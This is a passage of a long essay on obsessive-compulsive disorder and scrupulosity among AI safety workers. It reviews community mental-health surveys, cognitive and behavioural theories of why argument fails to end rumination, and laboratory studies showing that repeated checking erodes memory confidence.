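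The published results also do not separate AI safety from the other causes. Someone who watches slaughterhouse footage and someone who reads forecasts of AI takeover may both tick "guilt" for different reasons.

The checklist format probably also raised the numbers. People tick more problems on a list than they think of unprompted, as the answers on fear of death suggest. Similarly, about three in ten people ticked loneliness and about three in ten ticked relationship difficulties, but only 13% mentioned either in their own words. The unprompted figures are probably too low, because people don't write down everything that troubles them, so the true figures may be somewhere in between.

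The biggest gap for this subject is that no question measured OCD or scrupulosity. Someone who lies awake over a deadline, someone who worries about everything, and someone who is rereading the same essay at one in the morning would all tick "trouble switching off". Telling them apart would require questions about what people do when the thought comes, how often they repeat that response, and whether the relief lasts.

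### Earlier surveys of effective altruists

Effective altruists have surveyed their own mental health several times, and one of those surveys asked about OCD. In *2021 EA Mental Health Survey Results* (Jennings, 2022), 29 of 322 people (9%) said they could use support with it. This is several times the rate of OCD in the general population, but the organizers sought people who were struggling and excluded four who said they weren't. Jennings also notes that the survey didn't distinguish clinical diagnoses from self-diagnoses or measure the severity of people's problems. The result therefore shows that some effective altruists want help with OCD, but it is weak evidence of how many have it.

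Two surveys from around the same time give a rough idea of how much recruitment can distort such a figure. *Data Analysis* (2019) examines the first survey devoted to the community's mental health, in which 45% of about 300 respondents had a diagnosis of at least one mental disorder. *Mental Health in the EA Community using SSC's 2019 Survey* instead uses a general survey of Slate Star Codex readers, who had no special reason to be thinking about mental health. The blog is popular with effective altruists. Of the 959 respondents who identified as effective altruists, 32.7% had a diagnosis, compared with 28.5% of the 4,158 who did not.

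The share with a diagnosis was 12 points higher when the survey was about mental health. The samples differed in other ways, but a gap that large is a good reason to distrust the exact percentages from any survey on this subject, including Greenberg's. The difference between effective altruists and other readers was only about 4 points. It could reflect who joins the movement, how the movement affects them, or how readily they see a doctor. The 2019 analysis also used twenty statistical models and found no significant link, positive or negative, between deeper involvement in effective altruism and mental illness.

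These surveys rarely use validated measures. *2023 EA Mental Health and Productivity Survey Results* (Jennings, Grossmann and Farkas, 2023) used a few standard single questions. Average life satisfaction was 6.6 out of 10, compared with 7.3 in the European Union in 2018, and 58% rated their mental health as good or better. Jennings and colleagues advertised the survey heavily among people interested in mental health, and say it can't show how common anything is in the EA community. A single question about life satisfaction would also miss much of what matters here, because a person can be satisfied with her life and still spend two hours a night on compulsive rituals.

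The only figures that connect OCD with worry about AI come from a 2016 survey of LessWrong readers. It included questions about Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes people who failed to help create it. Only 5% thought the argument was correct, but 21% had felt some anxiety about it. Readers with OCD were much more likely than others to have felt this anxiety.

Most of this worry was brief. About 1,500 people reported the longest they had ever worried about the basilisk, and 94% said an hour or less, or not at all. Thirteen said a month or more, including four who said years. If worry about AI catastrophe is distributed similarly, an average would hide the few people who need treatment. The comparison is imperfect because far more people take AI catastrophe seriously than ever believed in the basilisk.

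The same survey is weak evidence against the idea that OCD is unusually common in the community. Its organizers compared readers' rates of diagnosis with general population rates from Wikipedia, and found markedly higher rates of autism, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and depression, but not of OCD. But people who read a forum in 2016 may have little in common with people who work at an AI safety organization now.

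### Catastrophic stakes or ordinary working conditions

People in this debate agree that many people in AI safety are under strain, but disagree about why. Several therapists who treat people in the field think the subject matter is especially harmful. Their patients think about mass death at work, have to make decisions under great uncertainty, and often have families who find the subject odd. One therapist wrote about a client whose previous therapist had made her more anxious by treating her fear of AI as irrational.

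Bene, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that people may instead be suffering from long hours, competition for status and uncertain careers, and that they like to blame the importance of their work because it is more flattering. To test this, Bene compared Greenberg's figures with surveys of PhD students and postdocs, found with a chatbot's help.

The most comparable figures are for people who had considered leaving. The journal Nature surveyed about 7,600 postdocs, and 51% had considered leaving science because of work-related mental health concerns. Greenberg's figure was 45%, which included people who had only considered cutting back, so the postdocs look worse off, if anything.

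The other comparisons are looser. In Nature's 2019 survey of 6,320 PhD students, 78% ranked work-life balance among their top five concerns, which isn't the same as having trouble switching off. Among 302 Australian PhD students, 42% often had imposter thoughts, compared with 60% who ticked imposter syndrome in Greenberg's survey. In a study of doctoral researchers in Berlin, 24% were severely or very severely lonely. That is a stricter standard than ticking "loneliness", but the study took place during the pandemic.

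A meta-analysis of nine studies, with 15,626 PhD students, found clinically significant symptoms of anxiety in 17%. This is not directly comparable with Greenberg's 54% for people in AI safety, because the meta-analysis counted only people who scored above a threshold on a questionnaire, while Greenberg's figure includes anyone who experiences worry around their work.

Another commenter replied that the similarity supports the opposite conclusion. The commenter argued that academia has low pay, too many PhDs and little job security, while AI safety has more money. If people in AI safety are just as distressed, something else must be the cause, and catastrophic risk is the obvious candidate.

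This is a good argument if AI safety jobs are more secure, but Bene doubts that they are. A 2025 estimate counted about 1,100 full-time staff at self-described AI safety organizations, though it probably missed a few thousand people elsewhere. People who run training programs in the field expected 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowship places in 2026, many lasting only a few months. MATS, one of the best-known programs, recently accepted 4 to 7% of applicants. When it followed up with 18 fellows from one cohort five months after an extension of the program, six were doing independent research and three were unemployed.

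Academics with insecure jobs tend to have worse mental health. In a survey of economics faculty in Europe, 42.9% of those without a route to a permanent post had moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety, compared with 9.6% of those with tenure. Tenured professors are also older and have stayed in academia, so job security may explain only part of the difference.

Wise, Low and Darnell (2025), in *Positive effects of EA on mental health*, report that most respondents to a community survey thought effective altruism was neutral or good for their mental health. They also note that burnout is widespread in other fields, including nursing, teaching and social work. The Centre for Effective Altruism published the article and has an interest in the survey's favourable result. People harmed by the movement may also have left before the survey. If many had, one would expect the longest-standing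 members to be the most positive, but they were slightly less positive than newcomers.

Bene's case seems stronger on present evidence, at least for burnout, imposter syndrome and trouble switching off, which are common wherever ambitious people compete for short contracts. It is weaker for guilt and fear of extinction, which the academic surveys don't appear to have asked about. Both explanations can be true of the same person. A fellow whose contract ends in March may worry about the rent and about humanity, and each worry makes it harder to recover from the other. A fair test would give the same questionnaire to AI safety researchers and to machine learning researchers of the same age on similar contracts. Even a clear result would not show how many people in either group have OCD.

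### How many people an organization should expect

Without a survey of OCD in this field, the best starting point is the general population, with its rates of 1.2% in a given year and about 3% over a lifetime. At those rates, an organization with 200 staff should expect between two and six people who have OCD or have had it:

200 × 0.012 = 2.4

200 × 0.03 = 6

These are averages. At the lower rate, an organization of 200 has about a 91% chance of employing at least one person who has OCD this year, and an organization of 20 has about a 21% chance. Some of these people may not know they have it, and their managers almost certainly won't.

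The true number could be higher or lower. The speaker at EAGxBoston thought that effective altruism attracts scrupulous people. If that doubled the rate, the organization would have about five to twelve. But severe OCD keeps some people out of work, and people whose obsessions are about AI may avoid the field. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

Either way, OCD can account for only a small part of the guilt that Greenberg found. If 56% of the staff felt guilty about their work, that would be 112 people. At most about a third of people with OCD have some scrupulous symptoms, which would be about two people in this organization. Even if Greenberg's figure were double the true rate, a manager who assumed that an employee who felt guilty had scrupulosity would usually be wrong.

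A better estimate would require a large survey. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, got answers from about 125 researchers who work on making AI systems do what people intend. If five people in a sample of that size had OCD, the sample's rate would be 4%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 9%. To reliably tell a rate of 4% from one of 2%, researchers would need around 500 people, nearly half of the 1,100 staff in the 2025 estimate. They would also have to recruit people without advertising the survey as being about mental health.

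## Theories of why argument does not end the distress

Surveys have not yet established how many people in AI safety resemble Dana, but psychologists have several explanations of why an argument that calms her at eleven no longer does by midnight. Suppose a colleague gives her a sound argument that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, not the 30% she believed. She finds no mistake in it and accepts the new figure. Every theory below predicts that she will probably be ruminating again soon, but they differ on why, and so on what a therapist should try to change.

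### Relief as a reward

The oldest of these accounts comes from behaviour therapy. Salkovskis (1999), in *Understanding and treating obsessive-compulsive disorder*, recalls that in the 1950s and early 1960s many clinicians thought it dangerous to interrupt a ritual because they accepted the psychoanalytic view that rituals protected patients from psychosis. In the early 1970s the psychologist Jack Rachman and his colleagues took a different view, based on two-process theory. In this theory, a thought or object becomes frightening by association with something bad, and relief then rewards whatever the person does to reduce the fear. This is called negative reinforcement because the reward is the removal of something unpleasant.

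According to a rival theory of the time, rituals make people feel worse, which makes them doubt and ritualize more. In his experiments with compulsive washers and checkers, Rachman found that rituals brought relief instead.

If relief is the reward, the colleague's argument does some harm because it relieves Dana's dread. She learns to respond to dread by finding an argument, and a better argument would bring more relief and reinforce that response more strongly. She also doesn't find out what the dread would have done if she had left it alone.

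The theory explains well why Szeth kept reopening the same few posts, but explains less well why Dana became preoccupied with the thought of extinction when a colleague who has read the same essays did not.

### Inflated responsibility

Rachman and de Silva found that at least 90% of people have intrusive thoughts, and that the content of these thoughts is much the same in people with and without OCD. In *Obsessional-compulsive problems*, Salkovskis (1985) proposed that the difference lies in how people interpret them. In his theory, someone who takes an intrusive thought as a sign of danger becomes anxious, and someone who takes it as a sign of loss becomes sad. A person develops compulsions only if she takes the thought to mean that she may be responsible for causing or preventing harm.

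In his 1999 paper, Salkovskis defines this responsibility as the belief that one has "pivotal" power to cause or prevent bad outcomes that seem essential to avoid. These outcomes can be real or purely moral, so the definition covers both Dana's fear of extinction and her guilt about her salary. Once she feels responsible, her mood drops, she watches for the thought, and related thoughts come to mind more easily. She also tries to discharge the responsibility, often with an unusually strict standard for when she may stop. All of this makes the thought more likely to return.

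The colleague's argument changes the probability, but even at 10% everyone may still die, and Dana still believes that preventing it depends on her. She may also feel a duty to check the argument, because she would be to blame if it were wrong and she had relaxed. If the colleague's visit calms her, this may be because she now shares the responsibility with someone. Salkovskis writes that therapists have long known that disputing an obsession does no good, and he compares giving reassurance to helping a compulsive washer wash.

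He also notes that some obsessions concern events far in the future, such as burning in hell, so experience cannot disprove them as it can other fears. Someone who panics because he thinks he is having a heart attack will know within the hour that he was wrong. Dana could go ten years without a catastrophe and still fear that one is coming.

Researchers disagree about how well the evidence supports the theory. Salkovskis, Wroe and colleagues state their finding in the title of their paper, *Responsibility attitudes and interpretations are characteristic of obsessive compulsive disorder*. But an international working group also studied the beliefs that supposedly turn intrusive thoughts into obsessions. Its findings, which Aardema (2024) calls disappointing in *Highlight 2.6 Key Learning Points*, cast doubt on the idea that particular beliefs are specific to OCD. Both sides have a theory to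 defend, and both could be partly right, since a belief can be common in OCD and in other disorders too.

In AI safety it is hard to say when a sense of responsibility is inflated. If only a few thousand people work on the problem, each may matter more than most employees do. But that is still far from being pivotal, and the outcome is even less likely to depend on what one researcher does at one in the morning.

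### Thought-action fusion

Rachman (1997) proposed in *A cognitive theory of obsessions* that obsessions come from catastrophic misinterpretations of one's own thoughts and last as long as the misinterpretations do. He and the psychologist Roz Shafran, with others, studied one of these misinterpretations, thought-action fusion, which has a moral form and a likelihood form. The philosopher Jesse Summers gives an example of each in Wisehart's podcast episode *Is It Possible to Be Too Good?*. In the moral form, a person who imagines bumping into you is as upset with himself as if he had done it. In the likelihood form, a person who imagines you stumbling on your way out believes that imagining it makes you more likely to stumble.

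Suppose Dana, worn out, catches herself thinking that she would rather the catastrophe came soon than go on waiting for it. If she concludes that part of her wants everyone to die, her colleague's argument about the risk doesn't address her distress, because she is still someone who had that thought whether the risk is 30% or 10%.

This account therefore fits guilt better than it fits fear of extinction. Szeth, for example, did not believe that rehearsing arguments changed humanity's chances. There is some evidence of a similar divide within OCD. Siev, Berman and colleagues (2025), in *Obsessional Cognitive Styles In Scrupulosity And Contamination OCD*, found that beliefs about thoughts were associated with scrupulosity but not with washing symptoms. They suggest that more extreme obsessional thinking may partly explain why scrupulosity can be hard to treat.

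### Intolerance of uncertainty

In Greenberg (2025), *A conversation with a person with OCD*, the journalist David Adam describes years of obsessions about HIV, which began when he was about 19. If he scraped his leg on artificial turf, he would worry that an infected player might have bled on the same spot. He used to call a helpline, where staff told him the risk was very low. He felt relieved until he went to bed, when he would think that "very low" was not zero and that he should call again in case he had left something out. When the staff began to recognize his voice, he put on accents and made up slightly different stories.

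The staff were right about the risk, but Adam wanted to know that he did not have HIV, and no estimate could give him that certainty. Purdon (2013), in a review of research on compulsions, suggests that the need for perfect certainty may be the main thing that turns a routine act into a compulsion. On this account, Dana is no better off at 10% than at 30%, because she is uncertain either way. She can now also doubt whether the argument is correct.

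Moral questions have the same problem. Laura Crosskey, a clinical psychologist whom Wisehart interviewed, points out that nobody can be sure they have never hurt anyone's feelings or that they have given their employer their full effort.

This account is hard to separate from the previous ones. Salkovskis thinks people with OCD want certainty because they feel responsible, and are trying too hard to be sure they have done no harm. If not knowing is itself the problem, we would expect people to perform rituals over things they cannot influence as well. The content writer who spent a month looking up AI forecasts seems to be an example, since she had no part in building or regulating AI. But she may have felt responsible for protecting her own career, and Salkovskis's theory covers harm to oneself.

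### Inferential confusion

Kieron O'Connor and Frederick Aardema, who developed inference-based therapy, think an obsession starts as a doubt that the person has reasoned her way into, rather than as an ordinary intrusive thought. In what they call inferential confusion, she treats a possibility she has only imagined as a real probability in the situation in front of her, and discounts what she can see and what she knows.

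For example, a man locks his door, hears the bolt and sees that the door is shut. Then he thinks that locks sometimes fail, that he has been careless before and that there was a burglary on the next street. He concludes that his door may be open. His reasons are all true, but none of them is evidence about this door. If a friend points out that the lock is new, he will remember that new locks can have defects. Evidence does not remove his doubt because the doubt did not come from evidence, and a counter-argument gives him more material for the same story.

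Dana's doubt about her salary fits this description. Nothing happened today to suggest that she took the job for money. She started from the general truth that people deceive themselves about their motives, and her colleagues could not refute that by listing her sacrifices.

Her fear of an AI takeover fits less well. She cannot look at the future as the man can look at his door, and forecasting a new technology requires imagining possibilities. A therapist who called her whole fear inferential confusion would be making a claim about AI. The therapist can more safely apply the idea to doubts about what is in front of her, such as whether she understood an essay she finished reading five minutes ago.

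### Beliefs about thinking, and the signal to stop

The psychologist Adrian Wells traces the problem to people's beliefs about their own thinking. The trial protocol *Metacognitive therapy versus exposure and response prevention for obsessive-compulsive disorder* describes how, in his model, an intrusive thought first activates fusion beliefs, a broader category than Rachman's. People may believe that a thought can make them do something, make an event happen, show that it has already happened, or pass into an object. These beliefs make the thought seem dangerous. The person then turns to her beliefs about rituals, for instance that she has to answer the thought or she will never sleep. According to *A randomized waitlist-controlled trial comparing detached mindfulness and cognitive restructuring*, she continues the ritual until she meets an internal criterion for stopping, called the stop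 signal.

If Dana stops ruminating only when she feels certain, her colleague's argument gives her one more thing to go over until she does. The argument also doesn't weaken her belief that the thought needs an answer, and may strengthen it, because her colleague has just responded to the thought as if it did.

Some criteria for stopping are easier to meet than others. *The Termination of Checking and the Role of Just Right Feelings* (Salkovskis, Millar and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes objective criteria from subjective ones. Someone checking a door can listen for the click of the bolt or push the door to see if it opens. She can also wait until it feels right and she has no doubts left. In the study's interviews, people with checking compulsions relied on more criteria of both kinds than other people did. A person who ruminates about an argument or her own motives has no physical sign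 like the click of a bolt to check, so she has to rely mostly on feelings.

Psychologists who study worry have proposed that people use their mood to judge whether a task is finished, and take a bad mood as a sign that it is not. Thinking about extinction is likely to put Dana in a bad mood, which on this hypothesis keeps her from feeling finished, however good her reasoning is.

*The Seeking Proxies for Internal States (SPIS) Model of OCD* adds that goals such as escaping danger have no clear end, so people usually stop when they feel they have done enough. Someone with OCD may have trouble detecting that feeling and use a substitute, such as a fixed rule. This could explain why a person rereads an essay exactly three times.

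### Where the theories conflict

Salkovskis doubts that Wells's theory is new. In *The Relationship Between Obsessional Problems and Intrusive Thoughts*, he, Richards and Forrester write that descriptions of "meta-cognitive" factors echo the existing model. The two theories overlap, but a therapist following Salkovskis would examine Dana's belief that the outcome depends on her, while one following Wells would examine her belief that she has to respond to the thought and would not address questions about AI.

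Theorists also disagree about whether people with OCD have the wrong standard for stopping or a faulty sense of when they have met it. Salkovskis thinks the standard is too strict because so much seems to be at stake. The experiments in *When Too Much Is Not Enough* point to a fault in stopping. People with OCD were no more sensitive to potential danger at first, but acting on the danger did less to switch off their motivation to keep going. Cougle, Goetz and colleagues (2011) investigated whether washers keep going because of an automatic sense that something is "not just right" rather than a consciously applied criterion. If the feeling is at fault, Dana could adopt a reasonable standard and still not feel that she had met it, so she would have to learn to stop without the feeling.

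It is also unclear whether patients get better because their beliefs change. *Assessing the Impact of Metacognitive Therapy on OCD Severity and Beliefs* (Anwar, Younas and colleagues, 2026), a trial of Wells's therapy in Pakistan, found that beliefs and symptoms both improved, but patients' beliefs at the end of treatment did not account for their later improvement. This is a problem for the theory, though the questionnaire covered general beliefs about thinking, not stop signals. *Metacognitive Change During Exposure and Metacognitive Therapy in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* did measure stop signals, and patients whose stop signals changed more during treatment reported fewer symptoms. Since both changed over the same weeks, either could have caused the other.

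In *Obsessions, compulsions, motivation, and responsibility for harm*, Salkovskis and Freeston respond to the psychologist O'Kearney, who complained that cognitive theories as a whole do not adequately explain why compulsions are compulsive and repetitive. A natural candidate explanation is that relief rewards the compulsion. The theories can be combined in other ways too, since one person may have an inflated sense of responsibility, a faulty stop signal and a habit that relief has strengthened for years.

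### An illustration with numbers

Salkovskis observes that the perceived probability of a threat interacts with how awful it seems, so a person can be very distressed by something she considers unlikely. Persuading her that the threat is even less likely may therefore leave her distressed, though nobody has shown that people calculate probability and awfulness together in their heads.

Suppose Dana can stop thinking about a danger only when

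probability × felt loss < 1

and that the felt loss from an AI catastrophe is 1,000. Before her colleague's visit, the product is 0.30 × 1,000 = 300. Afterwards it is 0.10 × 1,000 = 100. The argument has removed two-thirds of the danger, which is a remarkable achievement for an argument, and the product is still a hundred times too high. Only odds below 1 in 1,000 would let her stop. If every further argument cut the probability to a third, she would need five more.

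An argument that there is no danger at all might not help either. Suppose the probability is zero if the argument is right and still 30% if it is wrong. The product is then 300 times the chance that the argument is wrong, so Dana would have to be about 99.7% sure that it is right. She suspects that she wants it to be right, so she will not be that sure.

The same rule gives her no trouble with everyday risks. If the felt loss from a burglary is 5 and the chance is 1%, the product is 0.05, and she can leave the house without worrying. Her friends may be puzzled that someone so sensible about everything else is so hard to reassure about AI.

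Her multiplication shows how much is at stake, and a funder choosing between projects should care whether the product is 300 or 100. Her mistake is using it to decide whether to keep thinking. The value of another hour of thinking depends on whether that hour could change what she does. Another hour at one in the morning on an essay she knows by heart almost certainly could not, at either probability.

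Dana therefore needs a different rule for stopping. She could stop when she has decided what to work on tomorrow, or at half past nine. She can follow either rule whether the probability is 10%, 30%, or Christiano's roughly 50%, though she may go to bed just as frightened.

### Scrupulous guilt and moral insight

In *Clean Hands?* (2019), the philosophers Jesse Summers and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argue that scrupulosity is a mental illness and not a form of virtue, though someone who ruminates about her own failings may object that she simply takes morality more seriously than other people do. Summers and Sinnott-Armstrong discuss several of their cases with Wisehart, including a man known as Big John. He greets everyone he meets on the way to his office, often with a handshake and a chat, and because the building is large, he arrives late.

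Like millions of other Christians, John believes he should love his neighbour as himself. Unlike them, he is fixed on one way of doing it, can't adapt it to circumstances such as a colleague in a hurry, and can't settle down to work if he has missed someone. Summers and Sinnott-Armstrong think anxiety explains all of these differences. A moral judgement should depend on the morally relevant features of a situation, but John's depends mainly on what will calm him down. Birondo's (2020) review, also titled *Clean Hands?*, quotes their conclusion that in the most corrupted cases such a judgement is "plausibly no longer a moral judgment at all".

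John may be entirely sincere. Summers suggests that his belief could begin to develop when he feels anxious on his way to work and guesses that he has not shown enough love for his neighbours. He greets everyone, feels better and takes this as a sign that he guessed right. The relief reinforces both the ritual and his belief that it is a duty. Similarly, Dana might cancel an evening off, feel her guilt fade, and conclude that the evening would have been wrong.

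Sinnott-Armstrong describes a scrupulous donor who gives $100 a day and still feels bad because she could have given $200. If she gave $200, she would think of $500. If she feels guilty whatever she gives, her guilt doesn't indicate how much she ought to give.

However, anxiety alone does not discredit a moral judgement. In *Moral Anxiety*, Kurth defends the unease people feel before a new or difficult moral decision, because it makes them notice that the decision matters, reflect on it and look for information. A researcher has this useful kind of anxiety if her unease about publishing a dangerous result leads her to ask two colleagues before she decides. John's anxiety, by contrast, does not lead him to find out whether his colleagues want to be greeted.

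Reviewers found other weaknesses in the book. It justifies treating people who object to treatment partly by showing that their moral standards are arbitrary and inconsistent. In another review, *Clean Hands?*, Huang replies that many people have inconsistent moral beliefs and nobody thinks they need a therapist, so the argument must depend mostly on the anxiety. Birondo notes that Summers and Sinnott-Armstrong see strong signs of moral OCD in Ignatius of Loyola and Martin Luther but never explain why the two should count as extremely devout and not as ill, though perhaps they were both. A movement that hopes to produce unusually dedicated people should expect some cases that are just as hard to classify.

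#### Duties without a limit

Sinnott-Armstrong thinks morality lends itself to scrupulosity for two reasons. Its demands can seem absolute, so inconvenience is no excuse, and some seem unlimited, because a person could always have given a little more money or time.

Both features are prominent in a principle from the philosopher Peter Singer that has been very influential in effective altruism. It holds that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. The principle always applies, and when the bad thing is human extinction, hardly any evening off seems comparably important. Under this principle, failing to help is also much like causing harm, which fits an inflated sense of responsibility. Because the work is never complete, the person has to rely on a feeling of having done enough, which she may not get.

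In practice the principle has a limit, since someone who burns out will prevent less harm. But Dana has to estimate her own limit, and then she can lie awake wondering whether she is really tired or just lazy.

Some traditions let another person set the limit. *Clean Hands*, a review of the book in First Things, recalls a ruling by Rabbi Moshe Feinstein, for decades the most prominent authority on Jewish law in America. Someone had asked him whether it was permissible to play ball for a living despite the risk of serious injury, and he said it was. He cited a Talmudic precedent about fruit pickers who might fall from high branches, and held that people need not avoid the normal and reasonable risks of earning a living. A scrupulous believer might still worry that he had described his case badly to the rabbi, but he would have an answer he could accept. Effective altruism has nobody with the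 authority to tell Dana that she has done enough.

#### Demanding views can be right

None of this shows that Singer's principle is false. Many people hold demanding moral views calmly and act on them for decades, and a belief can be true even if someone holds it because of anxiety. Summers says that scrupulous people may do the right thing, and may sometimes do better than non-scrupulous people. The student thesis *Can't Help but Help* goes further, arguing that good deeds resulting from scrupulosity can be as praiseworthy as any others when the deeds and the compulsions behind them reflect what the person really values.

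Even if Dana has scrupulosity, it may be true that she ought to work more evenings than she does. Her diagnosis does not settle that question, and a therapist does not need to talk her out of her ethics. But her guilt at midnight is a poor guide to the answer, because she would probably feel it whatever the answer was. She would do better to wait for a calm afternoon to decide how much to work, perhaps with someone who shares her values but not her guilt.

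### If the fear is accurate

The main objection to applying these theories here is that psychologists developed them for exaggerated fears. Adam, for example, was not going to catch HIV from a football pitch. If the chance of an AI catastrophe really is 10% or 30%, explaining a researcher's distress the same way as his may seem insulting, and even dangerous.

The objection succeeds against some parts of the theories. *Third-Generation Cognitive and Behavioral Therapies for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (Veloso and Pereira, 2025) lists overestimation of threat among the beliefs behind OCD, but a researcher with a well-founded estimate is not overestimating the threat. Inferential confusion is a poor description of a fear that rests on evidence. Calling responsibility "inflated" also implies a comparison with how much responsibility the person actually has.

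The other mechanisms do not depend on whether the feared event is likely. Relief reinforces a ritual whether the danger is real or imaginary. A person can find uncertainty unbearable at any odds, and can wait to feel certain of something whether it is true or false. Summers makes a similar point about scrupulosity, where the person's belief about a risk may be correct and the disorder lies in how she reacts to it. For example, you would be right to believe there is some chance that a burglar will break into your house today, but something would still be wrong if you never went out because of it.

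Salkovskis takes the same approach with patients who want a guarantee before they give up checking. The therapist tells them he cannot promise that nobody will burgle their house, but he can promise that their OCD will continue if they keep checking.

The stakes with AI are far higher than with a burglary, so many decisions about it call for far more care. A team deciding whether to release a powerful model should demand much more evidence than someone leaving for work. But the team can write down beforehand which tests the model has to pass, then check whether it passed them. Waiting to feel certain doesn't add this kind of care, and it uses up hours in which Dana could have slept or designed a better test.

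A manager could also misuse these theories by calling an employee's warnings obsessive because they are inconvenient. The theories don't justify this, because they explain what a person's thinking does for her, not whether her conclusions are true. An employee with severe OCD may be right about a flaw in a safety test, and examining the test is the way to find out. Applying the theories to Dana is also still an inference from patients with other fears.

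### Four questions that separate inquiry from ritual

If the content of a fear cannot show whether someone is investigating it or performing a ritual, the evidence has to come from how they think about it. The theories suggest four questions about that thinking. The table gives the answers for Dana on two occasions, when she reads an essay for a funding decision and when she rereads it in bed.

| Question | Before the funding decision | In bed at midnight |
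|---|---|---|
| Is there new information? | Yes, she has not read the essay before | No, she nearly knows it by heart |
| Does a decision depend on it? | Yes, which of two projects to fund | No, nothing she could do before morning |
| Is there an end point? | Yes, she has to choose by Friday | Only when it feels settled |
| Does the relief last? | Yes, the question stays closed until something changes | No, about ten minutes |

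One bad answer is weak evidence of a ritual, because good research can produce one too. Much of it has no decision attached, a mathematician may spend years on a problem without knowing whether the work will ever end, and someone who rereads an old paper may notice something she missed. Four bad answers on the same subject, several nights a week, are a good reason to suspect a ritual.

The question about relief needs some care because honest inquiry may bring no relief. Anna could read a new report and end up more frightened. In her case, it matters more whether the issue stays settled once she has decided what to do. People who keep themselves alarmed out of a sense of duty may not feel relief either, so the other three questions are more useful for them.

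A scrupulous person can also turn the questions into a ritual, and lie awake trying to work out whether she is inquiring or just ruminating. Asking them again the same night will give her no new information.

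## Laboratory experiments on checking, suppression and responsibility

Several of the theories predict what happens when a person repeats a check, pushes a thought away or hands responsibility to somebody else. Psychologists have tested these predictions by asking volunteers to do these things. Most of the volunteers were students without OCD, most sessions lasted minutes, and mistakes with a virtual stove could not cause a fire. But the experimenters knew which rings were on, so they could tell whether a volunteer was right. Nobody can check Dana's conclusion about AI in the same way.

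### Checking a stove twenty times

Van den Hout and Kindt wanted to explain why people who check a lot still don't trust their memory. For *Repeated checking causes memory distrust* (2003), they built a computer animation of a gas stove with six rings. Volunteers used a mouse to turn on three rings, turn them off and check them. They then identified which rings they had just checked, and rated how confident they were and how vivid and detailed the memory was. Half the volunteers then did twenty rounds on the stove, with various sets of rings, while the others did their rounds on virtual light bulbs. Everyone then answered the same questions about a final check of the stove.

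Van den Hout and Kindt ran the experiment twice, with 39 and 40 healthy volunteers. People who had kept checking the stove could still identify the rings about as well as before, but their memories were much less vivid and detailed, and they trusted those memories less. The people who had checked light bulbs showed no such decline. Van den Hout and Kindt think repetition makes the stove familiar, and people take in less visual detail from familiar things. The last check therefore leaves a faint memory, and the checker treats the faintness as a reason for doubt.

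The result has held up well. *How anxious checking makes us doubt our memory* (Jarrett, 2006) describes a version in which Adam Radomsky and his collaborators took 50 students to a real kitchen with an electric stove, and repeated checking again lowered their confidence. *OCD-like checking in the lab* (van den Hout, van Dis and colleagues, 2017) pooled 28 experiments with 1,622 people, only 93 of whom had OCD. The average loss of confidence was large, at 0.89 in Hedges's *g*, which is Cohen's *d* with a correction for small samples. The effect also varies a lot, and in a new population it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17 to 1.60.

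The pooled data also showed a small loss of memory accuracy (*g* = 0.34), which only three of the 17 experiments that measured accuracy had detected individually. The usual summary, that checking reduces confidence but leaves memory intact, is therefore slightly too strong. *Memory confidence and memory accuracy deterioration following repeated checking* (Abbasi Jondani, Yazdkhasti and Abedi, 2023) still describes the effect on accuracy in most experiments as little or none.

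In the same paper, van den Hout and colleagues tried an improved version of the task on 88 students. Confidence fell only in those who had repeated the task they were later tested on, whether it involved rings or bulbs. The students also got faster, levelling off after ten to fifteen rounds, as one would expect if checking were becoming automatic. About 85% of students could say which items they had been told to check, but fewer than half had actually checked exactly those items. Earlier experiments had measured only whether people remembered their instructions, so they did not show that people remembered what they had done.

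Doubt can also cause checking. *Believe in yourself* reports an experiment in which 91 students received false feedback about their performance on a memory test. Those who had been led to distrust their memory felt stronger urges to check after two further memory tasks. Checking and doubt can therefore cause each other, although neither set of experiments tested the full cycle in the same person.

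People with OCD may have some reason to distrust their memory and perception. Dar, Sarna and colleagues pooled 19 studies in *Are people with obsessive-compulsive disorder under-confident in their memory and perception?* (2022). They found that people with OCD performed worse than controls and felt less confident, but their confidence was further below normal than their performance.

The stove experiments support the theories about stop signals most. If someone checks until she feels sure, each check may make it harder to feel sure. The experiments don't contradict Rachman's finding that rituals bring relief, because he measured distress and they measure trust in memory. Dana could be calmer at a quarter past eleven but less sure of what she has just read.

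Checking itself may not be what reduces people's confidence in their memory. FORRT's *Further Evidence That Repeated Checking Leads to Reduced Memory Confidence*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, concerns a study in which simply encountering an object repeatedly also made people distrust their memory. Burns, Dalterio and colleagues (2020) reproduced the usual stove result, but their title, *Not all checking decreases memory confidence*, indicates that they do not think it applies to every kind of checking. One possible reason is that the rings in the stove task change from round to round, so by the end a volunteer has to distinguish the last three from about twenty similar sets, whereas Dana's essay is the same every night.

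### From stoves to sentences and arguments

Rereading an argument uses more than memory, so it matters whether repetition also undermines trust in other abilities. Dek, van den Hout and colleagues (2010), in *Repeated checking causes distrust in memory but not in attention and perception*, found in 70 healthy people that checking reduced trust only in memory. Yet Giele, who wrote her dissertation on this kind of repetition, reports that staring at something for a long time does make people unsure of what they see. Perhaps people come to distrust whichever ability they overuse. If so, someone who goes over an argument all evening should come to doubt her understanding or reasoning, even if she still trusts what she sees.

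There is some evidence that repetition affects people's sense of understanding. In *Paradoxical effects of compulsive perseveration* (2014), Giele, van den Hout and colleagues had 165 students say a short sentence, such as "the mug is clean", once, five, ten or twenty times. The more often they said it, the less certain they felt about its meaning. Looking at the mug while saying the sentence did not help. Most people have noticed something similar after repeating a word until it sounds strange.

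In *Perseveration induces dissociative uncertainty in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, Giele and her colleagues also compared 24 people with OCD and 24 without it, who repeated words either twice or twenty times. Repetition produced a dreamlike uncertainty in both groups, but more in the patients. The researchers had expected repetition to make related words harder to access, as "apple" might be after someone has said "fruit" twenty times, but they found no sign of this and so did not identify the cause of the uncertainty.

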